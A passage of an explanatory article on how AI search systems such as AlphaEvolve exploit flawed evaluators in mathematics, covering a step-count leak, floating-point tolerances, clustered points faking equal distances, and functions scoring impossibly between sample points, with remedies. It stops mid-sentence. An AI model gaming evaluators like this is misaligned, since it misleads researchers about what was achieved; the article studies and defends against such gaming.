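Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. For an n × n grid, the answer is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up to a whole number. For n = 2025 = 45², this gives 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112.

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode to look for a program that could construct such tilings. The score to be minimised was the number of tiles plus a penalty. The penalty was infinite if tiles overlapped, and otherwise added up how far each row and column was from having exactly one uncovered square. A single tile covering the whole 2025 × 2025 grid leaves every row and column one uncovered square short, so it scores 1 + 4,050 = 4,051. An easy legal construction uses 2n − 2 =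 4,048 tiles, so its score is only three lower. The optimal tiling scores far lower than both.

The prompt specified a construction that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the researchers ran one of these programs on other values of n, it was optimal for some but not others. They note that the construction for perfect squares differs somewhat from the one that is optimal in general.

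Whether this is gaming depends on what the researchers wanted. The program gives a complete and correct construction for the competition problem, because 2025 is a perfect square. But a perfect score is misleading for the general problem in the prompt, because the score covered only perfect squares, which make up just 45 of the first 2,025 values of n. The programs didn't need to exploit a bug or produce an illegal tiling to get that score.

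This seems best described as a faithful answer to a narrower question. Citing the score as evidence about every n would be misleading, but Georgiev and colleagues don't do that. They point out the restriction, plot the program's uneven results, and suggest testing how long AlphaEvolve would take to solve the problem for all n. Adding some non-squares to the evaluator would be an obvious way to start.

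### A step count in the input

A clearer case of gaming comes from algebraic geometry, which studies shapes defined by polynomial equations. Such a shape can have singular points, for example where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians try to remove these points with "blow-ups", which replace a point or a larger part of the shape with something that separates the different directions through it. One blow-up often isn't enough, so they need to know that the process of repeating them eventually ends.

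The usual way to prove this is with a ranking function, which gives each singularity a whole number, or a list of whole numbers compared in dictionary order. If every blow-up lowers the rank, the process must stop, because such ranks can't decrease forever. Mathematicians have ranking functions for ordinary number systems, but no general one for number systems of positive characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself some prime number of times gives 0.

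*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to look for a ranking function in a simplified setting. The evaluator simulates a series of blow-ups on a set of test singularities, passes measurements of each stage to the candidate function, and counts how often the ranks fail to fall as required.

In the first few runs, the functions exploited information about how long the simulation had been running. Each blow-up adds a new piece to the shape, called an exceptional divisor, and the number created so far could be read from the input. This number is effectively a step count. The main experiments stopped each simulation after at most 30 steps, so a rank of 30 minus the step count would fall at every step without going below zero. This would happen for any singularity, even one whose blow-ups never end, so such a rank is no evidence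 that the process stops.

Bérczi solved this by restricting the function to a fixed list of measurements of the current state, with no access to randomness or the history of the run. The evaluator also calls the function twice on the same measurements and requires identical answers. The restriction stops the function from reading a step count from its input, which the repeat test would miss because the function would give the same answer both times. The repeat test catches a function that keeps its own count of its calls, but it could miss one that adds to its count only when the measurements change. Running every call in a fresh process would stop that too.

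Even the repaired input contains some information about the past. One of the 26 measurements is the total multiplicity of the exceptional divisors in the current state. Under the simulator's rules, this total rises by a fixed amount at each blow-up while the simulator keeps choosing the same variable, and drops back when it switches to another. All three ranking functions that Bérczi reports contain a term that falls as this total rises, so part of their success may come from a limited kind of step counting.

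There is a good mathematical reason to keep the measurement, however, because established methods for removing singularities also use exceptional divisors to record earlier blow-ups, as Bérczi explains. It is hard to allow the information that a real proof could use without also allowing a clock. Bérczi presents the functions as the basis for conjectures, not as proofs, and found counterexamples to two of them outside the original test set.

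### Wrongly formalised statements

Proof checkers can have these problems too, even though they accept only complete logical proofs. Lean, a widely used proof checker, verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. But someone has to write that statement, and Lean can't check whether it means what they intended.

Consider Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

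```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

This version leaves out "greater than 2". The smallest prime is 2, so two primes can't add up to less than 4, and n = 2 refutes the statement. Lean would correctly accept the refutation, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain open.

This example is invented, but such mistakes are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, whose contributors have found and fixed 291 that didn't match the intended mathematics. At least 83% of the errors were made in translating accurate, explicit wording into Lean. In other cases the original wording left out a detail that mathematicians take for granted, or was itself wrong.

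AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the collection. Most of its successes turn out on inspection to be valid proofs or refutations of statements that were written incorrectly. The maintainers use these results to find errors.

Formalising a problem sometimes improves the original question. Erdős Problem 978 asks whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are "(k − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. After several attempts to formalise it, people realised that the question needed more conditions. One condition excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the same prime raised to that power, since the answer for those is trivially no.

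An extra condition can also make a formal statement too easy to prove. The formal statement of Erdős Problem 124, which Boris Alexeev solved with an AI theorem prover called Aristotle, contained an unintended condition of this kind. Aristotle's proof never used the condition, so the proof also holds for the intended version. Lean would also have accepted a proof that relied on the condition.

Vague wording can lead to several formal versions with different answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses an AI system that settled nine formal statements drawn from seven Erdős problems. Only four of those problems were unambiguously resolved. In Problem 741, the answer depends on what "density" means. The system disproved the version that uses exact density, the limit, as N grows, of the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to a set. It proved the version that uses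 upper density, the largest value the share keeps approaching. The version that uses lower density, the smallest such value, remained open.

Problem 728 was also vague. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an early AI proof settled one version of the problem, but it wasn't clear whether Erdős had intended that version. A further attempt with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January 2026, and people then regarded the problem as fully resolved. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that, in general, a proof of an encoded or weakened version doesn't by itself settle the intended conjecture.

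Software can solve only part of this problem, as Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark shows. They use a program called Comparator, which checks each submission against a trusted copy of the statement. It rejects a submission that proves a different statement, redefines a term the statement depends on, or assumes the result as an axiom. This stops an AI system from replacing a hard problem with an easy one, but Comparator can't check whether the trusted copy is faithful to the original problem. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, reviewed all 18 statements that the team had formalised by machine. The other 50 came from the *Formal Conjectures* collection.

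The format of a question can also allow a trivial answer. One problem asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7. If the formal version left a blank for the answer, a system could fill it with the definition of the quantity, which would be correct but useless. Adamczewski and Bloom instead wrote three separate statements, one for each possible value. They did this because every task had to be something to prove or disprove, but it also blocks the trivial answer.

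Writing the statement before anyone has a proof helps because nobody can then adjust it to suit the proof. When a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in 2026, people checked it against a statement already in *Formal Conjectures*. The collection also contains 2,144 small test statements, many of which check that definitions behave as expected in simple cases. These serve the same purpose as running a cap set evaluator in dimensions where mathematicians already know the maximum.

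### The work of getting an encoding right

Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took no more than a few hours. Other accounts suggest that the first setup often needs revision. Bérczi ran about eleven blow-up experiments, each lasting between three hours and two days, and says that redesigning the tests, measurements and scoring took the most time. Early versions of the success criterion required the rank to fall at every step, which proved too strict, so later versions required a new lowest rank at least once every five steps.

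A second report, Bérczi's *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), describes about ten runs for each of three problems. Several short runs worked better than one long one, partly because they let Bérczi close loopholes. Bérczi treats the evaluator as the mathematical specification, so changing it changes what the experiment means.

One of the three problems concerned Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Each square has a sign, either even or odd, and Bérczi wanted a rule that pairs up squares of opposite sign. If the score only counted sign changes, a rule could trivially maximize it by sending every even square to one particular odd square and every odd square to one particular even square, which would pair up almost nothing. Bérczi therefore required that applying the rule twice return the original square,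 and only then scored how often the sign changed. In all three problems, the evaluators typically also tested each candidate on several randomly relabelled copies of the same object and used the worst or nearly the worst result, so that programs couldn't benefit from arbitrary labels.

The mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues also often launched a short exploratory run, checked the output, and restarted with a modified setup before committing to a run of several days. Some tracked a second number alongside the main score, such as the best score among candidates with no violations. One participant said, "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". Bäuerle and colleagues had earlier observed experts inside Google DeepMind, who typically started with a clear mathematical objective but spent many months working out which constraints and scores led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

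Language models now write much of the code that encodes a problem. In Bäuerle and colleagues' system, an AI assistant turns the user's description into a starting program and an evaluator, which lets mathematicians who rarely write code run experiments. In internal tests, both the descriptions and the generated setups were sometimes wrong at first. One participant found that asking the assistant to update a single function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. Bérczi also used language models to write evaluators, and repeatedly checked and edited the code for the blow-up experiments.

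## Numerical tolerance

Even when an encoding matches its author's intent exactly, the evaluator may be unable to check it exactly. Most evaluators for geometric problems use floating-point numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, so many results have small rounding errors. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 in Python gives 0.30000000000000004.

Suppose one circle has radius 0.2 and centre (0.2, 0.5), and another has radius 0.1 and centre (0.5, 0.5). They touch at a single point, which circle packing allows. But Python computes the distance between the centres as 0.3 and the sum of the radii as slightly more than 0.3, so a strict check rejects the pair for overlapping.

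The usual remedy is a tolerance, a margin within which the evaluator treats unequal numbers as equal or a broken constraint as satisfied. For two circles at distance d, the check becomes

$$d \ge r_1 + r_2 - \varepsilon.$$

Without such a margin, a strict check can reject the best solutions, because they tend to have many exact contacts, and a rounding error at any of them could make the check fail. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) cites an online record table that lists 78 contacts for the best known packing of 26 circles in a unit square.

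A tolerance also raises the highest possible score whenever the loosened rule was limiting it. The maximum can't fall, because every legal arrangement still passes. In a tight packing, the rule against overlap limits the score where circles touch, so an optimiser that follows the score will tend to push them into each other until the overlap reaches ε.

### The block-stacking evaluator

In one of AlphaEvolve's experiments, the model noticed the tolerance and wrote it into its solution. The block-stacking problem asks how far a stack of n identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table without falling. For blocks of width 1 the answer is half of

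$$H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots + \tfrac1n.$$

A stable stack can get arbitrarily close to this overhang but can't reach it. Georgiev and colleagues used the problem to test whether AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode could find one rule that works for every n. Each program returned the positions of the blocks' outer edges, measured from the edge of the table. The evaluator returned the position of the top block, or −1 if the stack failed a balance test.

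The evaluator's code applies a constant, `FLOAT_TOLERANCE` (τ), in opposite directions in two checks. The centre of mass of the whole stack must lie more than τ inside the table's edge, which is stricter than the real problem. But the centre of mass of the blocks above any given block may lie up to τ beyond that block's edge, which is looser.

AlphaEvolve found the right form of the solution within one or two iterations. Counting blocks from k = 0 at the bottom, its final program puts block k at

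$$\tfrac12\,(H_n - H_{n-k-1}) - 2\tau.$$

The first term is the textbook solution, and the second comes from the evaluator. The model's written reasoning mentions the strict test on the whole stack, and the model moves every block back by 2τ to pass it. This leaves the top block 2τ short of the true limit.

The stacks are stable and their scores are slightly too low, so this isn't gaming. But the program was meant to express a general rule about blocks, and it includes a number unrelated to them. Someone who wants the rule has to recognise and delete that number.

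The same evaluator would have accepted something worse. If every block uses the slack at its own edge, the top block can get arbitrarily close to

$$\tfrac12 - \tau + \left(\tfrac12+\tau\right)(H_n - 1) = \tfrac12 H_n + \tau\,(H_n - 2).$$

Since H₄ is about 2.08, a slightly unstable stack of four or more blocks could score above the true maximum. The evolved program doesn't exploit this. With a small τ the excess would be tiny, but a program that exploited it would appear to have beaten a proven limit.

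### Twenty-six circles

Small excesses matter more when people compare records to many decimal places, as they do for the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a unit square. Suppose an evaluator allows circles to overlap each other or cross a wall by up to ε. Every radius in a legal packing can then grow by ε/2, because touching circles would overlap by exactly ε. This raises the total by 26 × ε/2 = 13ε, or 0.000013 when ε = 10⁻⁶.

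The walls still have ε/2 to spare, which allows a little more. Take any arrangement that the evaluator accepts and subtract ε/2 from every radius. The circles no longer overlap, and they fit in a square of side 1 + ε. If S is the true maximum for the unit square, the highest score the evaluator can give is therefore

$$(1+\varepsilon)S + 13\varepsilon.$$

With S at about 2.636, the tolerance can add at most 15.6ε, or 0.0000156 at ε = 10⁻⁶.

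Systems competing on this problem have used different tolerances. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaEvolve allowed no overlap, while OpenEvolve allowed 10⁻⁶ and ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, allowed 10⁻⁷. They say OpenEvolve came close to AlphaEvolve's score. Their own system searched with OpenEvolve's tolerance, and they then shrank the circles slightly to get a strictly legal packing. *CodeEvolve* (2025) gives the model AlphaEvolve's score as a target to beat and lists it in full as 2.6358627564136983.

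Agarwal provides a reference point that needs no tolerance. The packing is a list of 26 centres and radii, each written to 50 decimal places and treated as an exact fraction. Agarwal's script checks that each circle is inside all four walls and that each pair satisfies

$$(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2 \ge (r_i+r_j)^2.$$

Squaring both sides removes the square root from the distance formula, so the script needs only integer arithmetic. There are 4 × 26 = 104 wall conditions and 325 pairs, 429 checks in all. The radii add up to 2.635983084917…, which matches every digit given in the record table.

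The last two columns of this table are in millionths.

| Result | Tolerance | Sum of radii | Difference from exact packing | Most the tolerance could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 0 | 2.635862756 | −120.3 | 0 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 10⁻⁷ | 2.635983283 | +0.2 | 1.6 |
| ThetaEvolve, as scored | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6359857 | +2.6 | 15.6 |
| ThetaEvolve, after shrinking | 0 | 2.63598308 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Agarwal | none needed | 2.635983085 | 0 | 0 |

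ThetaEvolve's packing is a real improvement on AlphaEvolve's. The gain is nearly eight times what a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could add, and Agarwal's exact check confirms it. ThetaEvolve's packing is also asymmetric, unlike AlphaEvolve's symmetric one.

The ranking of the later systems is much less certain. ShinkaEvolve's score and ThetaEvolve's original score are both higher than the score of any legal packing in the record table, but the differences could easily come from their tolerances. After shrinking, ThetaEvolve's total matches Agarwal's to every digit given.

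Wang, Su and colleagues present their strict total as a new record, ahead of ShinkaEvolve. Their results table lists ShinkaEvolve at 2.63598283, but their appendix gives 2.635983283, so one of the figures may have a digit missing or added. ThetaEvolve's strict total is higher than the first figure but lower than the second. According to the appendix, ShinkaEvolve also reported a separate score with zero tolerance, which is the one to compare with a strict total.

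The tolerance complicates another comparison in the same paper. Wang, Su and colleagues tested whether ThetaEvolve does better when it trains its language model on the scores during the search. The best score was 2.6359857 with training and 2.6359834 without. Both exceed the best known legal packing, so this difference probably reflects how much of the tolerance each run used. The averages over three runs were 2.6359840 with training and 2.6359541 without. They differ by about 30 millionths, more than the tolerance could add, so at least some of that improvement is real.

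One way to avoid such disputes is to treat very close scores as ties. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) does this with the Python function `numpy.isclose`, which by default counts totals of this size as equal if they differ by no more than about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. This margin covers any gain that a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could add. Under this rule, ShinkaEvolve, ThetaEvolve and Agarwal's packing all tie, and AlphaEvolve still scores lower.

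Gideoni and colleagues spent $20 on each method. Their rerun of ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598. They got 2.632 by asking a model for many independent programs, and 2.63590 by generating programs in rounds, with a random selection of earlier working programs in the prompt. The differences between these results are all too large to count as ties under the tie rule. But the rule would also count a genuine improvement of 20 millionths as a tie, and Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that small improvements to mathematical bounds can matter.

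Shrinking the circles is a better remedy when the packing is available. If an evaluator used a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, subtracting 10⁻⁶ from every radius removes any overlap or wall crossing it allowed and lowers the score by 26 millionths. ThetaEvolve's best score drops to 2.6359597, which still beats AlphaEvolve's, as Wang, Su and colleagues point out. A more careful adjustment lowers the score less. A better packing may still exist, since the lowest upper bound Agarwal could prove is about 2.7169.

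### Points almost on top of one another

Shrinking the circles can fix a packing that slightly violates its constraints because those constraints are inequalities. When a problem instead requires two quantities to be *equal*, such as two distances, even a difference of 10⁻¹² violates the requirement, and there may be no nearby arrangement that satisfies it.

Paul Erdős originally asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no three other vertices at the same distance from it. Ludwig Danzer found a polygon that has no such vertex, and Fishburn and Reeds later found one in which the same distance works for every vertex. The version with four other vertices is still open. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has at least four others at the same distance from it.

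Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to find an arrangement of points in which certain distances are equal. Terence Tao, one of the four authors, reports in a blog post, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Tao, 2025), that the first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the evaluator treated the distances to them as equal.

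An invented example shows how such a polygon could work, though it may not resemble AlphaEvolve's. A long, thin polygon of length 1 has eight vertices, four at each end. Each group of four is evenly spaced across a small width w, along an arc of radius 1 that curves slightly outwards to keep the polygon convex. From any vertex, the distances to the four at the other end differ by at most about w²/2, which is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ when w is 10⁻⁵.

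A stricter tolerance would not help. An evaluator that required agreement to 10⁻¹² would accept the same design with w = 10⁻⁶. By w = 10⁻⁸, the differences are smaller than the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers near 1, so even a test for identical numbers might pass. In circle packing, making the tolerance a thousand times smaller reduces the possible gain by the same factor, but here the polygon would get a full score at any tolerance, despite being nowhere near a counterexample.

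Georgiev and colleagues changed the score instead. They rescale the polygon so that its largest distance is 1. For each vertex, they sort the distances to the other vertices and pick the four consecutive distances that are closest together. The error is how far these distances dᵢ are from their mean d, measured as the largest of the ratios d/dᵢ and dᵢ/d. As printed, this equals 1 for equal distances, so the code presumably subtracts 1. They then divide the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so a polygon with a very short side needs far more accurate distances to get a good score.

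The invented polygon shows why they would divide by the square. At a corner vertex, the error is about w²/4. The shortest side is w/3, so the result is

$$\frac{w^2/4}{(w/3)^2} = \frac94,$$

however small w is. Squeezing the points together no longer helps. If the evaluator divided by the shortest side itself, the result would be 3w/4, and the trick would still work.

Rescaling deals with the related trick of placing one vertex so far from the others that it is nearly the same distance from each of them. Once the evaluator shrinks the polygon to size 1, the others form a tight cluster, and the short sides between them incur the same penalty.

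With the repaired score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible. This is some evidence that the repair hadn't made the test too harsh. AlphaEvolve found no polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distance. The repair can't rule out a true counterexample, because its error would be exactly zero however short its sides were. It could still make a counterexample with very short sides hard to find, because polygons close to it would score badly.

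Spherical designs also require exact equality. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere chosen so that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues used an error measure that is zero only for a true design and accepted any value below 10⁻⁸. AlphaEvolve found point sets that appeared to improve on the known results for degrees 19 and 21. The researchers describe these as high-precision candidates and leave it to future work to prove that true designs lie nearby.

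### Banning doubtful objects

Some evaluators avoid unreliable calculations by rejecting any object that would need them. Georgiev and colleagues did this for the "happy ending" problem, which asks how many points in general position (no three on a line) are needed to guarantee that some k of them form a convex polygon with k corners.

To improve the known lower bound, AlphaEvolve had to place 2ᵏ⁻² + 1 points without creating any convex k-gon. The score counted the convex k-gons, and fewer was better. Points on a single line form no polygons at all, so they would get a perfect score if the evaluator allowed them. Points very close to a line cause a subtler difficulty. A program can test whether three points a, b and c turn left or right from the sign of

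$$(b_x-a_x)(c_y-a_y)-(b_y-a_y)(c_x-a_x),$$

which is twice the area of their triangle, with a sign for its direction. When the triangle is thin enough, rounding can change the sign or turn the result into zero, and the program may miscount the polygons.

The evaluator gave a score of minus infinity if any two points were too close together or any three formed a triangle with too small an area. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve found 2ᵏ⁻² points with no convex k-gon, which matches the known bound. With one extra point, it always produced a set with exactly one convex k-gon.

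As with cap sets, the solved cases also test the evaluator. For k = 4, 5 and 6, the extra point always creates a convex k-gon, so a count of zero would have been an error, and AlphaEvolve never reported one. A real improvement was possible only for k = 7 and k = 8.

The ban excludes some valid arrangements, because whether points form a convex polygon doesn't depend on how thin the triangles between them are. The threshold also has to be low enough for the number of points. An attempt at k = 8, for example, might require 65 points in a unit square. These can be joined into at least 63 triangles that don't overlap, so at least one triangle has area 1/63 or less, and a threshold above 1/63 would reject every arrangement. A failed search also gives no evidence about sets with triangles thinner than the threshold allows.

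Georgiev and colleagues used a different restriction for a problem about points and lines. The Szemerédi–Trotter theorem limits how often n points can lie on m lines, counting each point once for every line it is on. Up to a constant factor, the maximum is

$$n^{2/3}m^{2/3}+n+m.$$

A tolerance would make the score useless here. A program could draw all the lines through one spot and put all the points within ε of it, and the evaluator would count every point as on every line, for a total of nm. With 1,000 points and 1,000 lines, that is 1,000,000, whereas the expression above gives 12,000.

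The researchers instead required the points to have whole-number coordinates and the lines to have rational slopes and intercepts. A program can then use exact fractions to check whether a point lies on a line, with no tolerance. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve readily found one of the main known constructions, a rectangular grid of points with lines chosen to pass through as many of them as possible.

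Georgiev and colleagues note that some arrangements of points and lines can't exist with whole-number coordinates. These arrangements need irrational numbers, since rational coordinates can all be multiplied by a common denominator to give whole numbers. Requiring whole-number coordinates is therefore a significant loss, because the known constructions include grids built from number systems that contain irrational numbers, and the researchers hoped to find more kinds of construction.

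An evaluator can sometimes handle irrational numbers exactly. It can store a + b√2 as the pair of fractions (a, b), for example, and multiply two such numbers using the rule

$$(a+b\sqrt2)(c+d\sqrt2) = (ac+2bd) + (ad+bc)\sqrt2.$$

Two numbers in this form are equal only if both fractions match, so the evaluator again needs no tolerance. But someone has to choose the number system before the search begins, and each choice excludes arrangements that need a different system.

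Tao recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic for evaluators that programs might exploit. Interval arithmetic computes with ranges guaranteed to contain the true value, so an evaluator can accept a constraint only when the whole range satisfies it. This prevents rounding from hiding a violation, but it slows calculations and rejects some legal objects. For two circles that touch exactly, the range for the gap between them will usually extend slightly below zero, so the evaluator can't confirm that they don't overlap. Shrinking the circles slightly solves this. Shrinking doesn't help with constraints that require equal distances, which interval arithmetic can disprove but usually can't confirm.

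## Constraints and integrals checked only at sample points

Problems about functions and continuous motion have a source of error besides rounding. A function has values at infinitely many points and a moving object passes through infinitely many positions, but a program can check only finitely many of them. A candidate can pass every check and still break the rules between the sample points, and more precise arithmetic at those points won't reveal the violation.

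### Irregular functions with impossible scores

The first of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues attempted went wrong in this way. Take a non-negative function f, slide a copy of it sideways by a distance t, multiply the two together and integrate. The result measures how much f overlaps with its shifted copy. The problem asks how large the smallest overlap can be for shifts between 0 and 1, relative to the square of the area under f:

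$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1} \int f(x)f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}.$$

A function equal to 1 on an interval of length 2 scores 1/4, because its area is 2 and its overlap at t = 1 is 1. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411.

AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The researchers hadn't yet thought of search mode, so each call to the model produced only one function. To get more out of each call, the evaluator also scored thousands of simple transformations of that function. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

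Georgiev and colleagues don't describe these functions, but one is easy to construct. Suppose the evaluator samples f at points spaced h apart between 0 and 2, and tests the shifts t = h/2, 3h/2, 5h/2, .... For any sample point x, x + t then falls halfway between two sample points. Let f equal 1 at the sample points and 100 elsewhere between 0 and 2. The evaluator estimates the area as 2, because it reads only the 1s. But each product in the overlap is 1 × 100, so the estimated overlap at shifts near 1 is about 100, and the score is about 100/4 = 25. Isolated points don't affect an integral, so f has the same true score as a constant function, which is 1/4.

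A score of 25 is obviously wrong because it contradicts a theorem. A milder exploit that scored 0.40 would have looked like a large improvement on the record of 0.37.

Computing the integrals exactly would not be enough if the evaluator still sampled the shifts. Suppose f consists of 200 spikes of height 1 and width 0.001, placed 0.01 apart, and the evaluator tries only multiples of 0.01. The area is 0.2. At a shift of 1, half the spikes line up with other spikes, so the overlap is 0.1 and the evaluator's score is 0.1/0.04 = 2.5. At a shift of 0.005, no spikes line up, so the true score is zero.

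### Exact scores for step functions

Both tricks fail if every candidate must be a step function, constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals, and the evaluator uses the exact formulas for such functions. Georgiev and colleagues say they would use bounded step functions if they tried the problem again, because that setup improved the known bounds in several related problems.

In one of these, f is a non-negative function on an interval of length 1/2, and the aim is to make the highest point of its autoconvolution,

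$$(f*f)(t) = \int f(x)f(t-x)\,dx,$$

as low as possible relative to the square of the area under f. The answer matters for the study of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

Suppose f has n steps of width h = 1/(2n), with heights a₀, …, aₙ₋₁. The autoconvolution is a sum of contributions from pairs of steps. As t increases, the overlap between two steps grows linearly from 0 to h and then shrinks linearly back to 0, so each pair contributes a tent shape. The corners of all these tents lie at the same evenly spaced points. The sum is therefore linear between neighbouring points, so its maximum on each interval occurs at an endpoint.

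This means that the highest point of the autoconvolution is at a corner. The values at the corners are h times

$$c_k = \sum_i a_i a_{k-i},$$

where the sum includes only heights that exist. The area under f is h times the sum of the heights, so the score is

$$\frac{h \max_k c_k}{h^2\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2} = \frac{2n \max_k c_k}{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}.$$

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) uses the same formula. For two steps with heights 2 and 1, the values of c are 4, 4 and 1, and the score is 4 × 4/9 = 16/9, or about 1.778. This proves that a ratio of 16/9 is achievable without checking any points between the corners. In the failed experiment, the overlap is also piecewise linear in t, so its minimum is at a corner or at one end of the range of shifts.

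Another problem asks how closely an autoconvolution can resemble a flat-topped block. The score to be maximised is

$$\frac{\int (f*f)^2}{\left(\int f*f\right)\max (f*f)},$$

which can't exceed 1. The integral of the square also has an exact formula, because a straight segment of width Δ that goes from u to v contributes Δ(u² + uv + v²)/3. A common shortcut is to average the squares at the two ends, which gives Δ(u² + v²)/2. That overstates the contribution by Δ(u − v)²/6, so the error always raises the score, and it is largest for jagged functions. This would be an easy error to miss, because the best functions that AlphaEvolve found really are very jagged.

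An exact calculation can still give the wrong score if it uses the wrong formula. In a variant of the first step-function problem, f can take negative values, so its autoconvolution can too. If the autoconvolution's values at the corners are 2 and −5, the largest absolute value is 5, but the absolute value of the largest number is 2. Wang, Su and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's code computed the second quantity, whereas the problem as they state it uses the first. Under their formula, AlphaEvolve's result of 1.4557 and the earlier record of 1.4581 both score substantially worse. Georgiev and colleagues list the two versions as separate problems, with bounds of 1.4688 for the first and 1.4557 for the second.

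### Where the records stand

Researchers have since improved on all of AlphaEvolve's results in the following table.

| Problem | Better scores are | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak of an autoconvolution | lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | 1.502862 |
| Flattest autoconvolution | higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 | 1 (the exact limit) |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 |
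| Largest minimum overlap under shifts from 0 to 1 | higher | 0.37 | no valid result | 0.4103779 |

The current figures for the lowest peak and for Erdős's problem come from a mid-2026 version of the online table *A curated collection of optimization constants*. Most of the recent progress on the lowest peak came from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which reached 1.50286 with a function of 30,000 steps.

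On the flattest autoconvolution problem, AlphaEvolve first reached a score of 0.8962 with a 50-step function, then 0.961 with 50,000 steps. Other searches had raised the record to 0.96366 by 14 November 2026. *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality* (Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić, 2026) proved that step functions can score arbitrarily close to 1, disproving mathematicians' tentative conjecture that the limit was lower. ChatGPT found the proof over a series of conversations, and the researchers also verified it in Lean. Their explicit example with a score above 0.99 has more than 10 to the power 10²⁶ steps, so a numerical search was unlikely to find it. The earlier scores were valid bounds but a poor guide to the limit, and their slow improvement might have seemed to support the conjecture.

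The problem on which the first evaluator failed is now almost solved. Chen and Gu (2026), in *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant*, proved that a score of 0.4103779 is achievable, while the best upper bound is about 0.410767. Their function combines a smooth curve with a spike 10⁻¹⁰ wide and about 6 billion high. Numerical integration could easily give the wrong value for such a function, but its score is proven, so irregularity alone doesn't show that a candidate exploits the evaluator. A rule requiring wider steps would lower the achievable score only slightly on this problem, since by Chen and Gu's formula a spike 0.001 wide still guarantees about 0.4095.

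### Negative between the grid points

Many problems require a function to be positive or nonnegative over a whole range. Georgiev and colleagues name this requirement as a typical source of leaks, because an evaluator that tests it at a finite set of points can miss violations between them.

Suppose an evaluator checks the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, and a program submits

$$f(x) = (x-0.35)^2 - 0.001.$$

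The grid points nearest to 0.35 are 0.3 and 0.4, where f equals 0.0025 − 0.001 = 0.0015, and f is larger at all the other grid points. The function therefore passes every test, even though it is negative from about 0.318 to 0.382, with f(0.35) = −0.001. The function cos(20πx) is a more extreme case, since it equals 1 at every grid point and −1 halfway between each neighboring pair.

A finer grid catches both of these functions, but a program can then submit one with narrower dips. The evaluator needs a limit on how far a function can fall between samples. If the second derivative of f never exceeds M in absolute value, then between two neighbouring grid points

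$$f(x) \ge \min\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) - \frac{Mh^2}{8}.$$

For the quadratic, M = 2 and h = 0.1, so the deduction is 0.0025. The lowest sample is 0.0015, which gives a guaranteed minimum of −0.001, and the evaluator rejects the function. (In this case the guaranteed minimum is also the true one.)

This is an example of worst-case scoring, in which the evaluator gives a candidate the lowest score consistent with what it has checked. Tao recommends this approach whenever a measurement is uncertain. If the evaluator has calculated the worst case correctly, a function's behavior between the samples cannot raise its score above the true value. But the evaluator has to work out M itself, for instance from the coefficients of a polynomial, because a program that supplied M could understate it.

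Chen and Gu avoid sampling altogether. Their overlap is a polynomial on each of four stretches of the range, and they had to show that it never falls below 0.99999999. To test whether a polynomial p of degree d is non-negative on an interval, they measure how far along the interval x lies with a number u, which runs from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end. They then write p as

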